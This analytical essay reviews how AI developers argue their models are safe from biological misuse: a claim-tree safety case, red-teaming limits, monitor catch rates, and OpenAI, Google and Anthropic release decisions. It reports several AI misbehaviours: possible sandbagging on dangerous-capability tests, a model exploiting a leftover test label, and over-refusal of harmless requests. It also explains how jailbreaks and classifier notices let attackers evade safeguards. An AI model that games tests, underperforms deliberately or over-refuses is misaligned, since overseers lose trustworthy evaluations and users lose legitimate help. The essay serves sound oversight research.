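Sudden failures are a realistic concern. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a developer could not repair its safeguards after such a discovery, it would have to restrict a product that earns it money. The safety case offers only the company's own policy as evidence that it would restrict the product. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse their response before release, and a record of successful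 drills would be better evidence than a written promise.

### The claim tree

The safety case arranges all of this as a tree in which each claim depends on the ones indented beneath it. In simplified form:

- The assistant does not raise this class of risk above the threshold.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
  - While the safeguards and policies are in place, its help along that route keeps risk below the threshold.
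    - The developer corrects dangerous deployments within one month.
    - The evaluations do not underestimate risk one month ahead.
      - The main red-team test is conservative.
        - The requests represent what attackers would ask.
        - The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones.
        - Red-teamers are more capable than novices, with comparable resources and good incentives.
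        - The model behaves the same way in tests as in use.
      - The test of account bans is conservative.
      - The uplift model does not underestimate current risk.
      - The simulation does not underestimate what would happen if safeguards suddenly failed.
    - The estimate for one month ahead is below the threshold.
  - The safeguards stay in place throughout deployment.

Eleven of these claims have no further support, so the argument depends on them. If each were 95% certain and independent of the others, the chance that all eleven were true would be about 57%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same difficulty in part of a cybersecurity safety case. Being 95% confident in a conclusion that depended on seven components required 99.3% confidence in each.

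The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic here, because one false claim would not necessarily push the risk over the threshold. A cautious estimate elsewhere could compensate. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that confidence may be easier to achieve when the claim itself contains a probability, and a limit on expected harm is close to such a claim. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) goes further and recommends giving a range for every input and simulating how the uncertainties combine. The result would show how likely the risk is to exceed the threshold, which a single estimate cannot do.

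A safety case also needs a clear conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises another published argument, about whether a model could secretly pursue its own aims, because its main claim was under-specified and its tests only weakly supported that claim. Clymer and colleagues state their main claim more precisely, but they never give the threshold a value, so a developer would still have to choose and defend one.

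The safety case supports the last claim in its tree with the developer's commitments and the argument that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But one of Anthropic's own settings caused the classifier outage on its contractor platforms. This weakens the claim, so the evidence for it should include regular checks that the safeguards are running everywhere people can reach the model.

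### Representative requests

If the test requests are harder to get answered than the ones attackers would make, the evasion curves overstate the protection. The problem is worse when there are many routes to harm, because no set of requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues reply that a developer can test a deliberately easy case, such as a harmful task that closely resembles legitimate work. If red-teamers cannot get help with that task, they probably cannot get help with tasks that look more suspicious.

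This approach works well when experts can tell which requests are easiest. But in chemistry and biology, a classifier may have gaps its designers don't know about, so the easiest dangerous request may be one nobody thought to test. To check for this, the developer could ask a second group of experts to write another set of requests without seeing the first. If red-teamers evade the safeguards much faster on the second set, the first was not representative.

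Some requests are too dangerous to show to red-teamers. The developer can substitute safer ones, but it has to demonstrate that the safeguards treat the substitutes as strictly as the originals.

### Red-teamers and real attackers

The safety case requires red-teamers to be more capable than novices on average. To guard against a half-hearted test, the hypothetical developer sensibly hires contractors with proven skill at defeating safeguards, pays bonuses for results and drops those who perform much worse than the rest. It also gives the contractors no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer the model to pass.

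They do not solve the problem that a red team is much smaller than the user base. If one person in a hundred would find a fast jailbreak, a team of 20 equally skilled people would miss it about 82% of the time, but among 1,000 users somebody would almost certainly find it and could share it. Clymer and colleagues answer that red-teaming continues after release, and that red-teamers can search public forums and buy jailbreaks on black markets as attackers would. This should catch jailbreaks that spread widely, but one that stays within a small private group could escape notice.

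Failure to find a jailbreak is hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's composition, instructions, tools and number of attack rounds can all change the result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little finding no harmful answers shows about rare failures. Suppose a tester considers it equally likely that a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate fall only from 1 to 0.77.

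Kaur's calculation is less of a problem for skilled red-teaming than for a fixed list of prompts. A procedure that usually defeats weak safeguards and rarely defeats strong ones provides much more evidence per trial. A developer could show that its red team meets this standard by having it attack a deliberately weakened version of the system. If the team breaks the weakened version quickly and makes no progress on the real one, that failure is much stronger evidence that the real safeguards are strong.

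### Expert guesses about rare events

The number of attempts, the damage from each success and the chance of succeeding without AI all come from expert judgement. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to set common thresholds for AI companies with a similar formula, which multiplies attempts by the probability of success and the harm. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks, which happen often enough to supply data. They found the evidence for biology too limited to set a threshold, and concluded that nobody could test the formula against past outcomes because sophisticated biological attacks have hardly ever happened.

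Murray and colleagues point out that the historical record does limit how high the baseline can plausibly be. In the invented example, a baseline of 0.102 successes a year would produce about three successes in thirty years. The chance of seeing none would be about 5%, so a record with no successes would suggest that the baseline was too high. But this check applies only to the world without AI, and it cannot distinguish rare attempts from attempts that usually fail.

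Estimates of how much AI raises the risk vary with the scenario. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case where AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a complex virus and also shows significant results in a study of attack planning. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which OpenAI's o3 had already done by spring 2025, according to the study.

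Specialist knowledge does not guarantee good forecasts either. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters with strong track records predicted the results of the Active Site laboratory trial more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. A developer would be wise to include such forecasters when estimating the inputs and to publish how widely the estimates differed.

Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they believe an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They recommend conservative estimates but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

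A developer can depend less on the guesses by choosing safeguards that offset the assistant's advantage. In the invented example, success is five times as likely with the unprotected assistant as without it. Safeguards that multiply the time needed by five would cancel that advantage, whatever the number of attempts or the damage from each, as long as the assistant does not encourage more people to try. The developer would then mainly need the ratio between the chances of success with and without the model, which it can estimate, though still imprecisely, from trials with novices. For the models of mid-2025, the Active Site trial's pooled estimate was compatible with a ratio anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62, so a cautious developer would have aimed for safeguards that multiplied the time by at least 2.6.

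### Harms that need few requests

Evasion time deters attackers only if they need many answers. If evasion takes 8 hours per answer, a novice who needs 150 answers faces 1,200 hours of extra work. A trained scientist who lacks only three pieces of information faces 24 hours, which would hardly discourage anyone willing to carry out an attack. Monthly corrections would also come too late, since the scientist could finish within days.

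Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast-moving threats for future work. Their safety case can therefore support a decision about lone novices, but it cannot show that a model is safe to release in general. The claim that novices are the only important danger has to rest on capability evaluations and expert judgement, and it is becoming harder to defend because the potentially dangerous biology cases Anthropic described in 2026 involved working scientists and state-backed groups. For such users, a developer would do better to block the few most dangerous answers completely, or limit them to vetted people, than to make every answer slower to obtain.

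### Evasion times in real systems

Measurements of evasion time already exist, though researchers did not collect them for this model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that experts needed 40 times as long to find biological misuse jailbreaks in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said the time rose from minutes to several hours. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

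A 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak does not make an attack take 40 times as long. Suppose finding one takes six hours. If that jailbreak keeps working, the search adds less than 1% to a project of five working months. If daily repairs force the attacker to find a new one before every eight-hour working day, the project takes 1.75 times as long, still less than the 2.5 times required in the invented example. Novices would probably be slower than AISI's experts, so the true multiple could be much higher, unless somebody publishes jailbreaks for them to copy. Repair speed and the spread of jailbreaks may therefore matter more than the discovery time AISI reported.

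Anthropic's public challenge gives another rough comparison. The four people who completed it spent about 6 hours per answer, also less than the 8 hours required in the example. But these were the most successful participants. An evaluation that followed Clymer and colleagues would include the curves of everyone who tried, most of whom got far fewer answers.

Strong safeguards on one model also do little good if attackers can use another. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between leading models, so attackers blocked by one could switch to a less protected one. This affects the choice of baseline in equation 2. If the baseline includes an equally capable but poorly protected rival, the assistant under review adds little risk, and its developer could use that to justify weak safeguards.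 Every other developer could make the same argument. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by comparing the protected assistant with no assistant at all, and a developer that wants its safety case to justify its own safeguards should keep that comparison.

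## ChatGPT agent and Gemini under precautionary capability ratings

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent under its stricter biology and chemistry safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Two weeks later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an early-warning threshold for weapons risk. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, both companies added safeguards before they knew whether their models needed them. Neither published the kind of limit on expected harm that a quantitative safety case requires, so both relied on written rules and their staff's judgement.

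### OpenAI's ratings and who approves them

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to track severe risks, in December 2023. The framework's combined category for biology and chemistry has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. According to BGR, OpenAI meant novices with basic relevant training. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

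OpenAI uses different tests for its High and Critical thresholds. Novices tend to get stuck on laboratory work, so the High tests are mainly questions about failed experiments. Experts can already do that work, so the Critical tests are problems in biological design.

OpenAI has said that it won't release a High model until it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard it doesn't define numerically. Its staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. When OpenAI releases the model, it publishes a summary of both reports in a document called a system card.

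### The tests of ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can search the web, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results from the biological tests, most of which used a version trained not to refuse.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No better than earlier models | All the models beat the human average of 40% |
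| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | Above 63%, below 80% | 63% is the 80th percentile of experts; 80% is the experts' most common answers combined |
| Expert questions that need a thorough literature search, 10 questions | 4 correct | OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5 |

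The last row comes from SecureBio, which found the agent about as capable as o3, except that it was better at tasks that required finding and combining many sources. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with the agent. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. It still made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

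None of these results showed that the model had reached High. OpenAI instead argued that its previous models were already on the cusp of the threshold, and that recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together carry a model across it. This is a good reason for caution, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before could pass any threshold without seeing a large jump. But in making this argument, OpenAI didn't identify any result that would have led it to the opposite decision.

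### Layered monitors and their catch rates

OpenAI's threat model has two routes to harm. In the first, which matches the High threshold, the model helps a novice make and use a known biological threat. In the second, which experts consulted by OpenAI added, the model helps a trained scientist do the same. OpenAI expected an attacker to need persistent access over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic did.

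OpenAI sorted biological content into three groups. Weaponisation covers help with almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers practical help with designing, growing or modifying a biological agent that can reproduce, even if the purpose is a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse everything in the first group and to give no detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics.

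Two automated monitors then check all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides which group an answer belongs to and whether the user may see it.

OpenAI published the monitors' recall (the share of relevant content they caught) and precision (the share of flagged content that was relevant).

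| Monitor | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | A sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard cases, including past jailbreaks | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The system blocks dangerous content only if both monitors flag it. If both rates applied to the same material, together they would catch about 80% of hard cases (0.960 × 0.838). The model is also trained to respond safely, and it did so for 87.9% of the hardest prompts from expert red-teamers, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model without a High rating. If the model and the monitors failed independently, about 2.4% of hard attempts would get past both. If the monitors tended to fail on the same attempts as the model, the figure could be as high as 12%. These are rough estimates because OpenAI used different test material for each layer.

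The precision figures show that OpenAI accepted many false positives to catch more dangerous content. A false positive from the topic classifier only sends the content for a second check, but one from the reasoning monitor blocks a legitimate answer. About 35% of what the monitor flagged on the hard test set was acceptable. Because that set was full of borderline cases, the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary scientists get blocked.

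In addition to the monitors, automated systems and human reviewers look for users who seek help with biological threats. OpenAI can ban these users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. To test this process, it sent two days of red-team traffic through its review system. The system put all the active red-teamers in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them. This result is encouraging, but people paid to attack a system intensively are easier to spot than someone who spreads a few questions over several months.

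### Outside testing and the novice quiz

Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates tested ChatGPT agent and made 179 submissions, including 25 examples of the model refusing harmless requests. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the company either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three weaknesses that defeated some of the safeguard layers but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also judged the agent more resistant than other models it had tested similarly.

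The UK AI Security Institute found more serious problems: over four rounds, its testers identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The testers had an advantage over ordinary attackers because OpenAI let them read its policies and its monitors' reasoning. OpenAI reported patching all seven, but when it published the system card, it had not yet given the institute the updated system to test, so the institute could not confirm that the patches worked.

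OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped novices when its safeguards were on. Contractors with scientific backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous agents, one using ChatGPT agent and the other using only search engines and similar resources.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First agent of concern | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
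| Second agent of concern | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and did not find one, but a moderate effect is still possible. On the first quiz, given the margins of error, the effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

Unlike Anthropic's three-group trial, the study also had no group using an unprotected model, so it can't show whether the safeguards made any difference. OpenAI still cited the result as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous help from harmless-looking questions asked over several sessions. A one-hour quiz is poor evidence for that, because OpenAI's own threat model involves weeks or months of questions.

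OpenAI claimed that with its safeguards in place, users could not cause severe harm by the routes it had described. Later in the card, it acknowledged that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release. It considered this risk sufficiently minimised because jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried might be banned, and a bug bounty and rapid repairs would deal with those that became public. The later claim is more credible. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not predict how often a working jailbreak would be available, so events after release can't show it was wrong.

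### The High rating from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI also rated GPT-5's reasoning model High for the same reason, again without definitive evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extended the rating to all three models in that family, including the smallest, and by then High was the normal rating for a new OpenAI model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains more clearly what leads to a High rating. OpenAI compared the model's scores on four troubleshooting tests with "indicative thresholds" based on experts' performance. Because the model sometimes refused to answer, OpenAI also calculated the model's scores with every refusal counted as correct.

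| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but only two if refusals count as failures. The third test has 60 questions, so the two scores imply that the model got 38 right and declined to answer about 16. That is roughly 86% of the questions it answered. Unless the refused questions were much harder, it probably would have passed the 80% threshold if it had answered them.

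As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat the model as High, and said that laboratory uplift studies might change this decision. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, the company still had not established whether its models crossed the threshold. It has also not said how many tests a model must fail, or how small the uplift in a laboratory trial must be, before it would lower the rating. Without such criteria, the precaution can become permanent, and much of the burden falls on researchers who need the help it blocks.

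For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four design tests, including one on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra crossed none of the tests' thresholds. It came closest on a test of engineered viral shells used to deliver genes, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI called its thresholds preliminary and surveyed 14 outside experts to help set three of them. It also retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had used a label left in the test software to infer how many correct answers to expect.

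OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that both new models were again rated High in biology and chemistry, but Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI has begun preparing for a Critical rating in biology too. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders and is developing four attack scenarios to guide its safeguards.

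### Safeguards added since 2025

OpenAI has kept the two-stage monitoring system and added a classifier that tracks the model's internal activity while it writes. If this activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI can also apply stricter refusal rules to accounts that look risky. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the layers are less likely to fail for the same reasons.

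The model itself became much harder to jailbreak. On a fixed set of attacks seeking the most dangerous biological help, Astra refused 98.2%, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison overstates the improvement because OpenAI chose attacks designed to beat earlier models. Four private red-teaming organisations also failed to find a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt.

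The High rating does not guarantee this level of protection. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models with the same rating, the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6. On the same attacks, Sol refused 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. These figures exclude the monitors, which may make up the difference. If they don't, an attacker blocked by Astra may succeed with Luna.

Astra wrongly refused fewer requests overall, but its stronger refusals in biology also blocked more legitimate ones. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses to the most dangerous biology prompts rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while wrongful refusals of harmless ones doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

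SecureBio's independent test found the same trade-off, but with less favourable results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* noted that the best models refused more than 90% of high-risk prompts. OpenAI's 99.8% and SecureBio's 82.9% could differ without either organisation having measured badly, because they used different prompts and OpenAI graded answers against its own policy. Outside tests are valuable partly because they can expose disagreements about which requests a model should refuse.

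SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading checks on DNA orders. Versions with every safeguard running refused all such requests, so ordinary product testing would have missed the model's failure to refuse without the classifiers. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the public release. Developers who claim to have several layers of protection should let outsiders test each layer separately.

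### Trusted access for biology

OpenAI's monitors block some help that a scientist might need, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it was still building a programme to give vetted users fuller answers. By September 2026, it was calling this programme Trusted Access for Biology Research.

The programme is for organisations, which OpenAI verifies. It also reviews their planned use of the model and continues to monitor that use. Approved users can get some dual-use help that the monitors would otherwise block, but the highest-risk categories remain blocked. This arrangement resembles the middle tier in NIST's draft.

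Trusted access also gives OpenAI an alternative to banning users. If an account repeatedly triggers the monitors, the company may invite the user to apply for the programme, impose stricter blocking, or suspend the account. A scientist with a legitimate project then has a way to seek access, though a programme for institutions is less help to an independent researcher. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it acknowledged that the system's overall safety would depend partly on the security of the organisations admitted to the programme.

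OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life sciences model, which OpenAI put through the same design tests for Critical capability. The addendum also includes a section on trust-based access. Vetting users is more important for a specialised model because the abilities that make it useful to honest biologists could also help an attacker.

### Google's alert threshold

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, centers on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. In the version that applied in mid-2025, the CBRN level covered models that could significantly help an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties.

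Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, meant to give warning before a model reaches it. Developers test models only at intervals, and a model may improve between tests through further training or better tools. As a hypothetical example, if the critical level corresponded to 80% on some test and models typically gained 10 points between rounds of testing, an alert at 65% would leave room for one typical gain and some measurement error.

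When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, consulting outside experts where necessary, and prepares a response. If the model has reached the critical level, Google must develop mitigations and write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released in August 2025, spends extra computing time exploring several approaches to a problem. Google reported in the model card that the model had enough knowledge of some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. Google had not established that it had reached the critical level, so the company continued its evaluation and released the model with precautionary mitigations.

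### Triggers, numbers and public arguments

Google's written policy has an extra step, in which an alert leads to a review that determines what protection the model needs. OpenAI applies its High safeguards as soon as it decides that a model might be High. In the summer of 2025, the two systems had much the same result, because each company released a model with added safeguards before settling whether the model had reached the capability threshold. An advantage of Google's approach is that it defines the uncertain zone in advance. OpenAI's 2026 thresholds are easier for outsiders to check because the company publishes them beside the scores.

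The companies differed more in what they disclosed about their safeguards. OpenAI published recall and precision for ChatGPT agent's monitors, along with the number of universal attacks that testers had found. Readers can work out from the recall that the monitors probably missed about one hard case in five, and ask whether that is good enough. Google described Deep Think's mitigations in words and gave no catch rate from which readers could make a similar estimate.

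Neither company published its full argument for release. OpenAI says that its internal Safeguards Report contains information that could help attackers, and that its detailed attack scenarios could themselves be hazardous. It shared the scenarios with selected third parties for feedback. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the scenarios and descriptions of successful jailbreaks, but not to withhold how much residual risk the company accepts, since knowing that number would not help anyone get past a classifier.

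*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence, and for its detailed system card and extensive outside red-teaming. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted a more worried remark from Transformer, that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". Both assessments are fair, because OpenAI disclosed more than it had to but also chose the tests, set the thresholds, and decided that its safeguards were sufficient.

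A newer objection concerns the test scores. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspected that GPT-6.2 Astra was underperforming on dangerous tasks, deliberately or not. Thezvi pointed out that outside evaluators had reached different conclusions about the model's biological abilities. One found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. OpenAI had also reported that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

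The evidence for underperformance is thin, because evaluators who use different tests often disagree. Underperformance would hardly matter for High, since OpenAI already applies those safeguards, but it would matter a great deal for Critical, because OpenAI relies on low scores to conclude that the stricter rating is unnecessary. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, the company also ran most of the design tests on a version trained not to refuse. This guards against ordinary refusals, but not against a model that answers badly when it recognises a test.

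## Claude Fable 5 and the narrowing of a broad biology block

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model in two configurations with identical weights. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but nearly all questions about biology and chemistry went to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was available to a small number of vetted partners, with some restrictions removed. OpenAI and Google had added safeguards to models that might have reached a threshold, whereas Anthropic added its block after concluding that its model fell just short of one. Anthropic knew the block was broader than necessary and narrowed it in August.

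### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models defines two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. This threshold is close to the one behind the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could design, test and deploy a novel agent without recruiting such an expert.

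Anthropic treated Mythos 5, like earlier models, as having CB-1 capabilities. It concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this conclusion "much less clear and obvious" than before. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift.

These two conclusions are compatible only because CB-2 is about replacing experts, and a model could make an expert team much faster without replacing anyone on it. Anthropic's policy history (2026) shows that the company revised this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the launch, to "better track the threat model of concern". In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that the company's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift in making novel weapons. By June, Anthropic thought its best model could. Mythos 5 might therefore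 have crossed a threshold based on uplift to such actors.

Anthropic added new safeguards anyway, so the revision did not save it any work. But when a company revises a threshold shortly before one of its models comes close to it, outsiders need to know whether the model would have met the threshold under the old wording.

### The evidence for and against CB-2

Anthropic based its decision on automated tests and on exercises with small groups of experts.

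| Test | Set-up | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a crop's defence against an imaginary engineered pathogen | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Viral-shell prediction | Models predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble | Best of the Claude models tested |
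| Sequence design | Models analysed unidentified RNA sequences and designed better ones; 57 people had done the same task | Predictions above the 90th percentile of people; one design attempt in eight beat the best person |
| Attack-planning trial | Five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack | Moderate to high uplift at most stages, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Chemistry trial | Seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet | Clear uplift, mostly moderate |

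Anthropic considered the tabletop exercise its strongest piece of evidence for CB-2, because the model seemed to cancel out the specialists' advantage. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But every team used the model, so the exercise could not show that the specialists would have won without it. There were also only six teams. If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, and they could still do so if specialists kept a modest advantage.

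Anthropic ran the viral-shell test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Gene therapies often use harmless viruses to carry DNA into cells, and altering a virus's outer shell can stop the shell from assembling. The models had to predict whether altered shells would assemble, using variants that Dyno had never published, so they could not have learned the answers in training. Using only its own reasoning, Mythos 5 did better than specialised protein software. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, but shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and success at it is only an early warning of that risk.

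However, every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had beaten the specialised software. Mythos 5 stood out because it kept performing well when the testers supplied misleading training data, which made the other models perform worse. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

Two weaknesses counted most against CB-2. Reviewers rarely saw ideas they considered truly new, and the model tended to go along with a user's plan even after noticing flaws in it. Anthropic also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so it did not know whether they would work.

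Anthropic also observed that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes a lot of expertise in both science and AI. This reason is less convincing. It is reassuring about novices, but CB-2 concerns well-funded teams, which can hire both kinds of expert, as Anthropic did for its tabletop exercise.

Anthropic's publicity is also in tension with its finding that the model was weak at generating ideas. At launch, the company described Mythos 5 as its first model to consistently produce novel and compelling scientific hypotheses. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time, and an outside laboratory working on the same problem independently supported one of them. Both accounts could be accurate, because being more original than an older model is much easier than matching a world-leading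 specialist. Still, the hypotheses are evidence that the model reaches CB-2, and the case that it doesn't depends heavily on its ideas being weak.

### A broad block instead of a later release

Anthropic's older classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, the company said it was no longer certain this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific work.

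The narrow approach suits known weapons, since developers can describe in advance much of what an attacker would ask. But a team developing a new weapon would ask questions that look like ordinary advanced biology. Even knowing a project's purpose may not be enough to tell whether the work is dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and a blood-pressure drug that came from research on snake venom.

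Teaching a classifier to make these distinctions takes time, and Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it did so. It chose instead to release the model with "almost all biology queries blocked" and refine the classifier later, so that people in other fields could use the model straight away. This was a reasonable trade because few users lost much. The same approach would be much harder to justify in a field that a large share of customers depend on, such as programming.

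Fable 5 therefore had two layers of biological classifiers. The older ones still blocked weapons-related requests, as they did on Anthropic's other recent frontier models. The new ones covered much more of biology and chemistry and triggered what Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's apps sent the request to the newest model in the less capable Opus line, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. The API, the interface that other companies' software uses, still refused these requests by default, but developers could turn the fallback on.

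Redirection makes false positives much less disruptive. A student whose question about cell division triggers the classifier still gets a good answer, which is why Anthropic could tolerate so many false positives. The notice is fair to honest users, but an attacker can also use it to learn immediately which wording triggered the classifier.

Neither layer helps if someone steals the weights. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. But it did not think such states were prioritising this kind of theft, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. Its security standard had never covered every such attack, and Anthropic says that in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the standard's scope. The classifiers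 are therefore more useful against well-resourced groups that cannot steal a model than against the most capable states.

### The fallback model as part of the safeguard

A developer that redirects a dangerous request to a weaker model, instead of refusing it, still gives the attacker whatever help the weaker model provides. If *c* is the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches, *F* the uplift from the stronger model and *W* the uplift from the weaker one, then refusal removes *c* × *F* of the uplift, while redirection removes only *c* × (*F* − *W*).

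Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests, the stronger model gives 10 units of uplift and the weaker one gives 6. Refusing the caught requests removes 9.5 units, while redirecting them to the weaker model removes 3.8. If the developer then replaces the weaker model with one that gives 9 units, redirecting removes only 0.95, and even with a perfect classifier it would remove only 1.

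Going by published scores, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 seems to have been small on some tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Opus 4.8 scored 47%, both far above the experts' average. Opus 4.8 also beat the specialised protein software on Dyno's test when relying on its own reasoning. A user whose question about a failed experiment was sent to Opus 4.8 would therefore lose little help. The gap was probably larger in long design projects that call for judgement, which matter more for CB-2. The older classifiers, which also ran on Opus, were still the main protection against known weapons.

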